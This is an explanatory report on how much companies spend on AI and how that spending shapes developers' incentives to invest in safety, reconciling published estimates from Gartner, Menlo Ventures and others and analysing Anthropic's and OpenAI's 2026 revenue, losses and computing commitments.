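# Corporate spending on AI and the incentives it gives developers

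## What is being bought, and why would it affect safety?

Companies buy artificial intelligence (AI) in several forms. A bank may buy chatbot subscriptions for its staff. A software firm may pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and a hospital may buy a note-taking program without knowing whose model runs inside it. Most of these products depend on models from a few developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train general-purpose AI models.

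Business customers, meaning companies that use AI models or products built on them in their work, can make up most of a developer's sales. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, attributes about 80% of it to business customers who pay by usage. With that much money at stake, developers consider what customers will pay for when they hire staff and train and test models. People who study the industry disagree about whether this leads developers to put enough effort into safety, which here means keeping AI from doing harm.

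### Where a customer's dollar goes

A law firm might pay $1 to use a contract-review program. The application maker that sells the program has not trained its own model, so it sends each contract to a developer's model and pays by the token, the unit of text or data that a model processes. The developer rents computers from a cloud company, which owns the data centres and has bought its specialised processors from a chip maker.

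The split below is illustrative, but one ratio in it is real. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The developer in the table pays its cloud company at that rate.

| Seller | Revenue | Paid to the next seller | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application maker | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
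| Developer | $0.60 | $0.35 | $0.25 |
| Cloud company | $0.35 | $0.20 | $0.15 |
| Chip maker | $0.20 | – | $0.20 |
| Total | $2.15 | $1.15 | $1.00 |

The four sellers' revenues from the law firm's dollar add up to $2.15. Each company has reported its own sales correctly, but adding them counts some of the same money more than once, because the developer's 60 cents is part of the application maker's dollar, the cloud company's 35 cents is part of the developer's 60, and so on. An analyst who wants to know what customers spend can count only the final sale, or add up only what each company keeps after paying the next one, which also gives $1. If a single company wrote the program, trained the model, ran the data centre and designed the chips, it would report the same purchase as $1 of revenue.

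The law firm's dollar is deployment spending, which is money paid to use AI rather than to train models or build data centres. The developer spends only part of its share on answering the law firm. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and a larger sum went into computing for research and development of future models. A business that pays for today's model is therefore helping to pay for the next one, whose risks nobody has measured yet.

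Real supply chains are more complicated than the table shows. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing, own stakes in it and resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade, while Amazon held convertible notes and stock in Anthropic worth some $74 billion on paper. If Amazon invests $1 in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon gains $1 of cloud revenue without any outside customer buying anything. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) concludes that it is hard to tell how much of the cloud companies' AI demand would exist without their own investments. Competitors can also be suppliers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which trains rival models, $1.25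 billion a month through 2029, or $15 billion a year.

AI companies can record the same kind of sale differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. If the cloud company keeps $20 and reports that as its revenue, the two companies' revenues add up to $120 under Anthropic's method and $100 under OpenAI's. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the sale. A source told Axios that switching methods would lower Anthropic's total revenue by only about 6% to 10%.

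### Revenue, run rate, capital expenditure and investment

News reports on AI give several kinds of dollar figure for the same company. For example, a developer might sell $10 million of AI services a month from January to June and $20 million a month from July to December.

- **Revenue** is what a company earns from its customers over a stated period. For the year it is 6 × $10 million + 6 × $20 million = $180 million.
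- **Run-rate revenue** is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In December it is 12 × $20 million = $240 million, though the company has not earned that much in any twelve months.
- **Capital expenditure** is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. If the developer buys $300 million of servers that will last five years, its capital expenditure is $300 million in the year of purchase, and its accountants then charge $60 million a year against its profits.
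- **Investment** is money that someone puts into the company in return for a stake or a promise of repayment. If a fund buys $500 million of new shares, the developer has $500 million more in the bank and not a dollar more revenue.

The gap between revenue and run rate is widest when sales are growing fast. Anthropic's run rate stood at $9 billion at the end of 2025, by the account of Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, while Rijo gives its revenue for the whole of that year as $4.585 billion. By 31 October 2026 the run rate had reached about $81 billion. To get that figure, as Ehsan explains, Anthropic multiplied its usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and added a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12:

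run rate = 13 × (usage fees over 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Anthropic's actual revenue in the July-to-September quarter was $16.956 billion, or about $67.8 billion a year at that pace. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The $81 billion run rate, the $68 billion annualized quarter and the $33 billion nine-month total are different measures of the same company's revenue. Anthropic cautions that the run rate is not a forecast and that it can include fees from customers it later finds to be breaking its usage rules.

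None of these figures is profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Money from a share sale should also be counted separately from revenue. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its first public share sale, offered 801,351,354 new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. At those prices the sale would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees, more than Anthropic had earned from customers in its history.

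Capital expenditure can also be counted twice. A cloud company builds a data centre and recovers the cost over several years by renting it to developers. Anyone who adds the construction cost to the later rents counts the same servers twice, perhaps years apart.

"Safety investment" means the money, computing power, staff or time that a developer uses to reduce the harm its models may do, not the money that investors put into the developer. A developer can raise billions from investors and spend very little of it on safety.

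### Who bears the harm

Whether a buyer has reason to pay for safety depends on who would suffer without it.

Customer harm falls on the buyer or user of the product. If the contract-review program overlooks a penalty clause, the law firm loses money, so it has reason to pay for a more careful model. If such mistakes cost the firm $50,000 a year and a better model would halve them, the firm gains by switching as long as the better model costs less than $25,000 extra a year. This is the most promising case for a market in safety, but the buyer has to be able to tell which model is more careful, and a buyer who compares only test scores can miss the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points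 more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. In another study, researchers looked at more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong test results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Third-party harm falls on people who neither bought nor sold the product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a real person without that person's consent. The user gets the images and the seller gets paid, but the person depicted suffers the psychological and social harm. This user would pay nothing for a safeguard and might well pay to avoid one. A business customer has more to fear, since a victim may sue it or the press may name it. But it has reason to pay for safeguards only to the extent that it expects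 the harm to others to hurt it too.

Catastrophic harm is harm so large that the company responsible could not pay for it, up to human extinction. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon could cause it. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, a court could collect at most a tenth of the loss. Buyers are among the potential victims, but a law firm that pays extra for a model with better biological safeguards protects itself no more than it protects everyone who paid nothing. Its one purchase also barely changes the danger, particularly if a would-be attacker can use another model. The firm's owner therefore has almost no reason to pay extra as a customer, though they may care a great deal about the danger as a citizen. Several developers did release models with additional safeguards in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully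 help novices make such weapons. Few customers are likely to have asked for those safeguards, so developers are presumably motivated by more than sales.

### Externalities and the race to the bottom

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and so is left out of the price. Suppose an AI tool costs $80 to provide, sells for $100 and is worth $120 to its buyer, but does $50 of damage to a stranger. The buyer and seller each gain $20, so the sale goes ahead, although the three people together are $10 worse off than without the sale. A $10 safeguard that prevented the damage would leave them $30 better off than without the sale, but neither buyer nor seller has a financial reason to pay for it.

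Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI as a case of market failure. They argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. If a million people lose a dollar each, hardly any of them will find it worth suing. If the damage appears five years later, the managers who saved money on testing may have moved on. And someone who loses savings to a scam email has little hope of learning which model, if any, wrote it. Tracing is harder still because the developer, the application maker, the business that deploys the product and the person using it all share responsibility. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate.

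The argument implies that developers will tend to spend too little on preventing some harms, but it doesn't establish the size of the shortfall. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its case on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

Competition adds a separate problem. In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standards because the others might, and all end up worse off. For example, two developers might both want three more months to test a new model. If one waits and the other releases, the one that waited loses customers. So both release early, neither gains a lead, and both sell a less tested product. This differs from an externality, which can occur without competition, as when a monopolist pollutes a river. A race requires competitors,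 but it can happen even when the harm falls on the companies' own customers, if losing a sale hurts a company sooner than selling a bad product does.

Bengio's 2025 edition explains why AI might be prone to such races. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more user is cheap. Estimates at the time were $40 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and a few cents to answer a query. A company that gets ahead can therefore take a large share of the market quickly, which tempts developers to cut testing to gain the lead. Anthropic's serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue suggests that this cost pattern still holds. However, no single winner has emerged. In September 2026 Axios put Anthropic's expected annualised revenue at over $65 billion and OpenAI's at over $40 billion.

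However, the same edition adds that a developer that releases risky models may damage its users' trust and its own reputation, which over the long run could give it a stronger reason to invest in safety than the short-term pressure suggests. This argument is strongest for harm that people notice soon and can attribute to a particular company, such as when a product loses its customers' data. It is much weaker when the harm is diffuse, delayed or untraceable, because a company's reputation suffers only if people learn what it did.

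How easily customers can leave also affects a developer's incentives. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce or end their use with little or no notice. A developer with such contracts could lose a good deal of revenue within weeks of a public failure, and could lose the same customers just as quickly to a rival whose model is cheaper or writes better code.

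## How much do companies spend on AI each year?

Published totals for 2026 differ by a factor of 40. In May the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide AI spending of $2.59 trillion. Two months later Gartner (2026) forecast $64 billion of spending on AI models and the platforms companies use to build with them. Oxford Economics' *US AI is reshaping the composition of enterprise tech spending* (2026) puts US business spending at $230 billion, and the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures puts deployment spending at $176.8 billion in its annual report, *2026* (2026). *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) cites a figure of $307 billion for 2025 from IDC, another research firm.

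Most of the disagreement is about scope, the list of things that an estimate counts. The periods and countries differ too.

| Estimate | Amount | Period | Place | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner, May 2026 | $2.59 trillion | Forecast for 2026 | World | Chips, servers, devices, cloud computing, services, software, models |
| IDC, cited by Dubach | $307 billion | 2025 | World | Hardware, software and services sold together as AI systems for business |
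| Oxford Economics, April 2026 | $230 billion | "Today" | US | Software, cloud computing, IT services, devices, telecoms |
| Menlo Ventures, November 2026 | $176.8 billion | Annualised pace in September 2026 | Probably the world | AI applications and access to models, without model training |
| Gartner, July 2026 | $64 billion | Forecast for 2026 | World | Models and development platforms |

Corporate investment in AI is a separate measure from spending on AI. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts investment at a record $581.7 billion in 2025, including $344.7 billion in private funding and $214.4 billion in mergers and acquisitions. A company that buys an AI start-up for $1 billion adds $1 billion to that total, whether or not it uses AI.

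### What Gartner counts

Gartner's $2.59 trillion adds up forecasts for eight markets, shown here in billions of dollars.

| Market | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Share of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI infrastructure | 975.6 | 1,431.5 | 1,890.3 | 55.1% |
| AI services | 436.4 | 585.5 | 759.4 | 22.6% |
| AI software | 282.9 | 453.2 | 638.4 | 17.5% |
| AI cybersecurity | 25.9 | 51.3 | 86.0 | 2.0% |
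| AI models | 15.5 | 32.6 | 59.2 | 1.3% |
| Data science and machine learning platforms | 21.3 | 29.9 | 42.6 | 1.2% |
| Application development platforms | 6.6 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.3% |
| AI data | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.1% |
| Total | 1,764.9 | 2,595.7 | 3,493.4 | 100% |

Infrastructure covers AI chips, servers, network equipment, devices and rented cloud computing. John-David Lovelock, an analyst at Gartner, attributes AI spending so far mainly to technology companies and the largest cloud companies, and thinks that other businesses "have yet to really flex their spending potential". A large part of the $2.59 trillion is therefore the AI industry's spending on its own equipment. Gartner may also have counted some spending twice, because chips are built into servers and servers are used to provide cloud computing, and Gartner does not mention subtracting the sales between them in its announcement.

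The total also includes products that people bought for reasons other than AI. As Dubach explains, Gartner counts the full retail price of a product with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200. In September 2025, Gartner forecast a total of $1.478 trillion for that year, including $389 billion for devices. The newer table counts devices as part of infrastructure.

Gartner's $64 billion figure is far narrower, covering only end users' spending on models ($28.3 billion) and platforms ($36.0 billion). The matching lines in the May table total $70.9 billion, and Gartner did not explain the difference when it published the lower figure in July.

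### How Menlo reaches $176.8 billion

Menlo combines a survey of buyers with its own model of sellers' revenue. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 US business decision-makers between 8 and 26 September 2026, according to 岳's article in a Chinese business newspaper, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). Together they control more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). That is a little over 2% of the total, so nearly all the rest has to come from Menlo's model.

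The previous edition of the same report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), describes how the model was built. Tully and colleagues sort AI companies by sector, age and how they sell, and estimate revenue from public information and industry reporting. That edition counted models, applications and supporting tools, but left out chips, the running of models by cloud companies such as Amazon, and AI features inside existing programs. A survey of managers can also miss what employees buy for themselves. Tully and colleagues traced 27% of spending on AI applications to products that individual workers had adopted first, and thought the share might be close to 40% with personal credit cards included.

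The $176.8 billion is a pace rather than a sum that anyone has spent. Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026) makes this clear, but SaaStr presents the same number as what companies will spend in 2026. Suppose the annual pace rose from $33 billion, Menlo's figure for 2025, to $176.8 billion over 12 months, at a constant percentage rate. The money spent in those 12 months would then be the average pace:

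(176.8 − 33) ÷ ln(176.8 ÷ 33) ≈ $86 billion

This is less than half the headline figure.

Menlo surveyed only Americans, and commentators disagree about whether its totals cover just the US or the whole world. Dubach calls the 2025 figure US-only, while 岳 calls the 2026 figure worldwide. Developers' own sales are strong evidence for worldwide coverage. Menlo attributes $122.7 billion of its total to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Axios' figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together expected annualised revenue of a little over $105 billion in September, including sales to consumers and customers outside the US. Even if all of that revenue came from American businesses, Google would have to earn more than $17 billion from American businesses for the $122.7 billion to be US-only.

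The figure looks high even if it is worldwide, because OpenAI sells many subscriptions to consumers. Cloud sales may explain part of the excess, since OpenAI records only its share of some of them.

The 2025 edition put that year's spending at $37 billion, and the new edition puts it at $33 billion, probably because it excludes model training. Tully and colleagues had included $4.0 billion for the computing that companies use to train and adapt models, which equals the difference. The new edition measures deployment spending and treats model development separately, at an annualised $102.5 billion according to 岳. Menlo also cut its 2024 figure from $11.5 billion to $8.5 billion, which fits this explanation, although it left its 2023 figure at $1.7 billion.

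Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which receives more of this spending on model access than any other developer, and in OpenRouter, which supplied Menlo's data on how much agents use models. A large and growing market supports the value of both investments, which is a reason to compare Menlo's totals with company accounts where those exist.

Oxford Economics' total for the US alone is larger than Menlo's for the world, because Oxford Economics counts more kinds of spending. IT services, such as paying consultants to connect a model to a company's records, came to roughly $85 billion in 2025, more than devices and telecoms combined. Its total covers developing AI products as well as using them. Oxford Economics forecasts more than $1.75 trillion by 2030, or 22% of all US business spending on technology. If "today" means 2026, spending would have to grow by an average of 66% a year to reach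 that total.

### From $1.478 trillion to $37 billion

Dubach tried to connect the estimates for 2025 by starting with the largest and removing what the next publisher leaves out at each stage. He placed two totals of his own between IDC's estimate and Menlo's. The first, $123 billion, is the sum of 68 companies' AI sales. The second, $63.2 billion, includes only those sales supported by a regulatory filing or an executive's public statement.

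| From | To | What Dubach removes | Whose amounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner, $1,478 billion | IDC, $307 billion | Devices, $389 billion; servers, $268 billion; services, about $200 billion; broad software and other items, $232 billion | Gartner's for devices and servers; Dubach's for the rest |
| IDC, $307 billion | 68 companies, $123 billion | Resellers' margins, $40–60 billion; consulting, $60–80 billion; regional price differences, $20–30 billion; AI sales that companies do not put a number on, $15–25 billion | Dubach's estimates |
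| 68 companies, $123 billion | Documented sales, $63.2 billion | OpenAI, $25 billion; Anthropic, $19 billion; others without the required evidence | Press reports, executives' remarks and outside estimates; the cut-off is Dubach's |
| Documented sales, $63.2 billion | Menlo, $37 billion | Sales outside the US, $15–20 billion; AI that is not generative, $8–12 billion; a small consumer share | Dubach's estimates |

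Dubach needs to remove $1,171 billion to get from Gartner's figure to IDC's, but the items he lists total $1,089 billion. The $82 billion difference nearly equals the part of Gartner's $283 billion of services that he says he keeps. He seems to have removed all the services from the total but only $200 billion of them in his explanation. He then removes consulting again to get from IDC's figure to his own.

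In its May 2026 table, Gartner also raised its 2025 total from $1,478 billion to $1,765 billion, and its figure for services from $283 billion to $436 billion. A reconciliation that starts from the new total would have to remove another $287 billion.

Dubach subtracts resold revenue before he arrives at $123 billion, which makes it harder to see in the table. He removes $11 billion for overlap between Microsoft and OpenAI, and $7 billion for overlap between Anthropic and the cloud companies that resell its models. The $7 billion is his assumption, and no company has disclosed it. The overlap is larger in hardware. Dell, SuperMicro, HPE and Arista together report AI sales of about $77 billion a year, but much of that pays for chips that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have already reported selling. Dubach estimates that the four add only $10.75 billion of their own.

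The last steps of the bridge are its weakest. Dubach removes OpenAI and Anthropic for lack of documents, but Menlo's $37 billion includes both. Tully and colleagues estimated that businesses spent $12.5 billion on access to models, with 67% of it, or about $8.4 billion, going to the two developers. Dubach also keeps $41 billion of AI sales by Microsoft and Amazon, although Menlo excludes spending on running models on their clouds. If Menlo's 2025 total was worldwide, as the 2026 one appears to be, he should not have subtracted foreign sales either. He acknowledges that the close match at the end is partly coincidence. The early deductions are much more reliable. Devices, servers and services account for at least $857 billion of the $1,441 billion gap between Gartner's and Menlo's totals.

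A shorter version for 2026 avoids most of these assumptions by using Gartner's own categories:

1. Start with $2,596 billion.
2. Remove infrastructure, which includes devices, chips, servers and rented computing. This leaves $1,164 billion.
3. Remove services, which leaves $579 billion.
4. Remove cybersecurity, which leaves $527 billion of software, models, platforms and data.
5. Remove software, which leaves $74 billion.

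Menlo's $176.8 billion falls between the last two amounts, and software explains most of the gap between Menlo's and Gartner's totals. Gartner forecasts $453 billion of spending on AI software, while Menlo counts $77.3 billion on AI applications. The full price of an accounting program with a new AI assistant may count towards Gartner's total, but none of it would count under Menlo's 2025 rules.

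Resold revenue still has to be removed, but Gartner's categories don't allow it. The research group Exponential View has tried to do so by starting from sellers' revenue. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* illustrates the method with a customer who pays $100 for Cursor, a program for writing code. Cursor passes about $60 of that on to Anthropic or OpenAI, but Exponential View counts only the customer's $100. Its total for generative AI is $110 billion over 12 months, or $175 billion a year at the latest pace, which Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* dates to June 2026.

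Exponential View's figure is close to Menlo's, but it covers the whole generative AI industry three months earlier, while Menlo's covers business use. Menlo may also count some money twice. Its 2025 method adds spending on applications to spending on models and does not mention subtracting what application makers pay model developers. Menlo now puts independent companies' coding products at $10 billion a year. If those companies pay developers the same share as Cursor does, about $6 billion of that would appear again as developers' revenue.

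### Testing a forecast against Anthropic's sales

In May Gartner forecast that spending on AI models would total $32.6 billion in 2026, and in July it forecast $28.3 billion. Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year.

Differences in scope could explain some of this. Gartner may count subscriptions to Claude or a coding agent as software rather than models. Its July figure covers end users, so it may leave out fees that application makers pay to developers. Cloud sales are a less convincing explanation. Anthropic books their full price, but customers pay that price, so a measure of their spending should include it.

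How much would scope have to explain? Suppose Gartner's line for models includes a share *s* of Anthropic's revenue, the same share in both years. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025. It will be about $50.2 billion in 2026 if the last quarter merely equals the third. Suppose also, generously to Gartner, that no other developer's sales grow at all. The 2025 total of $15.5 billion then rises only by Anthropic's growth, and the forecast is high enough only if

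15.5 + *s* × (50.2 − 4.6) ≤ 32.6

This gives *s* ≤ 0.375. For the forecast to be right, Gartner would have to leave out more than 62% of Anthropic's revenue, and no other developer's revenue could grow. Neither is plausible. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers who pay by usage. Some of them are application makers, but paying for usage is close to the plainest meaning of spending on models. The forecast was too low, though how far depends on definitions Gartner has not published.

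Gartner's analysts were trying to predict sales that were multiplying within the year. When Dubach finished his count in May, his figure for Anthropic was $19 billion a year, taken from remarks by its chief executive. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion. Doubling Gartner's forecast for models would add just over 1% to its $2.59 trillion total, so an error in that forecast hardly affects the total. But it matters a great deal to anyone who uses the forecast for models to judge how much money developers receive.

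### A few companies spend most of the money

The best evidence on what individual companies spend comes from Ramp, which can see what its customers buy because it provides corporate cards and bill payment. In July 2026 alone, the top 1% of US businesses in Ramp's data spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The top 10% spent roughly $650 per employee that month, and the median company spent $11.95.

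Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, a separate analysis, gives similar monthly amounts of $7,450, $611 and $11.38, and compares the last to the price of one business subscription to ChatGPT or Claude. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) raised the July figure for the top 1% to about $8,000 after more transactions came in. Spending dipped in August, which Ramp attributes partly to summer holidays and price cuts. Multiplying the July amount by 12 would give $89,000 to $96,000 per employee a year, but a single month is a poor basis for an annual estimate.

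Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 businesses, 56% of which paid for AI in July (TechInformed, 2026). These businesses chose to be Ramp customers, so they are not a random sample of the US economy. Ramp counts rented AI processors as well as subscriptions and tokens, so some of the top 1% may be AI companies building their own products. It is also unclear whether the $12 median includes the 44% that paid nothing, because TechInformed calls it the median "adopter", which would exclude them, while PYMNTS calls it the median company. If it does include them, the typical paying company spends more than $12.

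Menlo's survey also suggests that a small group of companies spends very heavily, which pulls the average well above the median. Average spending rose to 4.7 times the previous year's level, while the median rose to 2.2 times, Campus Technology reports. Spending relative to budget showed a similar gap, with the average company spending about 2.5 times what it had planned and the median company about 1.2 times, according to SaaStr.

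New customers explain little of the growth. The share of companies paying for AI rose from 55% to 65%, an increase of 18%. If total spending grew 5.4-fold, spending per paying company must have grown about 4.5-fold. A developer that wants more revenue therefore has much more reason to study what its heaviest users want than what a company with a few subscriptions wants.

AI spending also varies by industry, though far less than it does between individual companies. Technology firms surveyed by BCG (2026) planned to spend 2.1% of revenue on AI that year and financial institutions 2.0%, compared with 0.8% for industrial and real estate firms. According to Oxford Economics, the finance, IT and professional services industries in the US each spent more than $40 billion on AI in 2025.

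### Where the budgets come from

Menlo asked companies which budgets had paid for the increase in their AI spending. New money covered 55% of it, software budgets covered 22%, and labour and other budgets covered the remaining 23% or so, according to SaaStr. These shares apply to the growth since 2025, about $140 billion on an annualised basis, not the whole $176.8 billion. In dollars, they are roughly $77 billion, $31 billion and $32 billion.

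Established software companies got more than half of the AI spending that came out of software budgets, by converting customers' existing licences into AI products. Newer AI companies got 9 percentage points, or $12.6 billion. Menlo estimates that this slowed the annual growth of online business software, a market worth more than $600 billion, from about 13% to 11%.

Menlo concludes from the 55% that AI is expanding markets more than it displaces existing spending. The survey answer is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the money for a new budget line still has to come from profits, borrowing, or hiring that the company would otherwise have done. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, says his firm paid for its agents by not replacing people who left, and that it now has three staff and more than 20 agents. A manager in a larger company might describe agents funded this way as paid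 for with new money if the unfilled posts were in another department.

AI has at least become a separate item in many budgets. The *Enterprise AI Report* (2026) from Madrona, another investor, found that 45% of companies have a dedicated AI budget and 74% plan to increase their AI budgets over the next 12 months. A dedicated budget is easier to measure, but also easier to cut, because a finance director can see the total on one line.

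### Growth since 2023

Menlo has the only one of these series that goes back to 2023.

| Year | Spending in the 2026 edition | Growth on the year before | Spending in the 2025 edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $1.7 billion | – | $1.7 billion |
| 2024 | $8.5 billion | 5.0-fold | $11.5 billion |
| 2025 | $33 billion | 3.9-fold | $37 billion |
| September 2026, annualised | $176.8 billion | 5.4-fold | – |

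Spending has grown about 100-fold on this measure, but the most recent increase may be overstated. Tully and colleagues described their 2025 figure as what companies spent that year, while 岳 describes every figure in the new series as annualised. If the $33 billion is a year's total, the 5.4-fold growth compares a full year's spending with one month's annualised rate. By the earlier calculation, 12 months of actual spending might come to about $86 billion, or 2.6 times the 2025 figure.

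Gartner's total is growing much more slowly, by 47% in 2026 and a forecast 35% in 2027, partly because it includes devices, servers and services that companies were already buying in large amounts. Gartner expects spending on models to grow by 110%, and Anthropic's sales suggest that even this forecast was too low.

Revisions to forecasts can badly distort growth rates. Gartner's May forecast for 2026 is 76% higher than its September 2025 forecast for 2025, but Gartner has since raised its figure for 2025. Growth is 47% when both figures come from the May table.

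Dollar totals also understate the growth in companies' AI use when prices fall. Ramp's index of what its customers pay for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68, so the same spending buys about 70% more tokens.

### Which estimate suits which question

AI developers' revenues are the most useful figures for judging how strongly business customers can influence developers, because the developers have already received this money and customers can stop paying it. Menlo's deployment total is the best substitute for companies that publish no accounts, though it is a rate of spending and Menlo owns part of Anthropic. Gartner's figures for spending on models looked suitable until Anthropic's sales exceeded them.

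Judging whether sales can pay for the data centres now under construction requires documented revenue. Dubach proposes his $63.2 billion figure for this purpose, since lenders expect repayment from income that auditors will accept. He left out Anthropic in May because it had published no accounts. It has now published them, so an updated figure should be considerably higher.

IDC's and Oxford Economics' estimates include the labour of installing AI systems, so they are more useful to a consulting firm sizing its own market. For someone studying the demand for chips or computing, the relevant figure is the infrastructure line within Gartner's $2.59 trillion total. Dubach also recommends Gartner's total for studying whether AI is changing the economy, because money spent on AI-equipped devices is still money spent. That total seems too broad for this purpose. Most people who bought a new phone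 in 2025 would have bought one even if it had no AI camera filter, so it makes sense to subtract devices first.

National and worldwide totals are nearly useless to a company setting its own budget. Campus Technology advises buyers to look at how their own workload is growing and what results it produces. A manager who wants an outside comparison can start with Ramp's median of about $12 per employee per month. The average is a poor guide because a few very large spenders have pulled it far above what most companies pay.

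## Do sales cover the cost of building AI, and what pressure does the gap create?

Sales do not yet cover the cost of building AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue fell just short of its operating costs, and OpenAI spent more than $2 for each dollar it earned. Google made a large operating profit, but it spent so much on data centres that more cash left the company than came in. Investors and lenders are making up the difference and expect to be repaid from future sales.

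### Anthropic's losses and commitments

Anthropic had $34.5 billion in expenses in the first nine months of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Its revenue was $33.2 billion, which left an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Its net loss for the same period was $104 billion, of which $94 billion came from an accounting adjustment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

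The adjustment concerns convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a fund lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares at today's price. If the share price rises fivefold, the fund's claim is worth $5 billion, and the company records a $4 billion loss. No cash has left the company, but its other shareholders own a smaller part of it than they would if the fund had to pay the new price. Anthropic's net loss mostly reflects the rapid rise in its valuation, so it is a poor measure of whether sales cover costs.

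The operating result is more useful. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, its only profitable quarter of the past seven. It blames the loss on $5 billion of short-term computing contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan reports that, with stock-based pay also excluded, Anthropic's margin was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter.

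Short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year deals, according to the prospectus. This helps explain why Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. These contracts set dates for payment, but they are not a loss or a debt today because Anthropic has not yet received most of what it agreed to buy. MarketWatch gives enough of the schedule to calculate the average payments for each period.

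| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's payments in the first year roughly equal a year of revenue at its third-quarter pace. They then rise by two thirds, to $116 billion a year. Computing cost 58% of revenue in the third quarter. For the higher payments to equal the same share, Anthropic would need annual revenue of $200 billion, three times its third-quarter pace.

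That would take only three more quarters of revenue growth at the latest rate, which was 47% between the second quarter and the third. But growth has slowed from 144% the quarter before, and lower prices and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic tells investors that it does not expect comparable growth and that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

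Investors have accepted the risk so far. Anthropic priced its IPO shares at $83, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, opened at $111.50 and briefly took the valuation above $2 trillion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). By early December the company was worth $1.4 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

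CBS News reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion, while Dina put it at more than $100 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed existing shareholders to sell alongside the company, so some of the money probably went to them. At $83 each, the 801 million new shares in the later draft would have brought Anthropic itself about $66.5 billion before fees.

### OpenAI and Google

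OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion without stock-based pay and about $13.5 billion with it. The loss without stock-based pay grew more slowly than revenue, going from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third.

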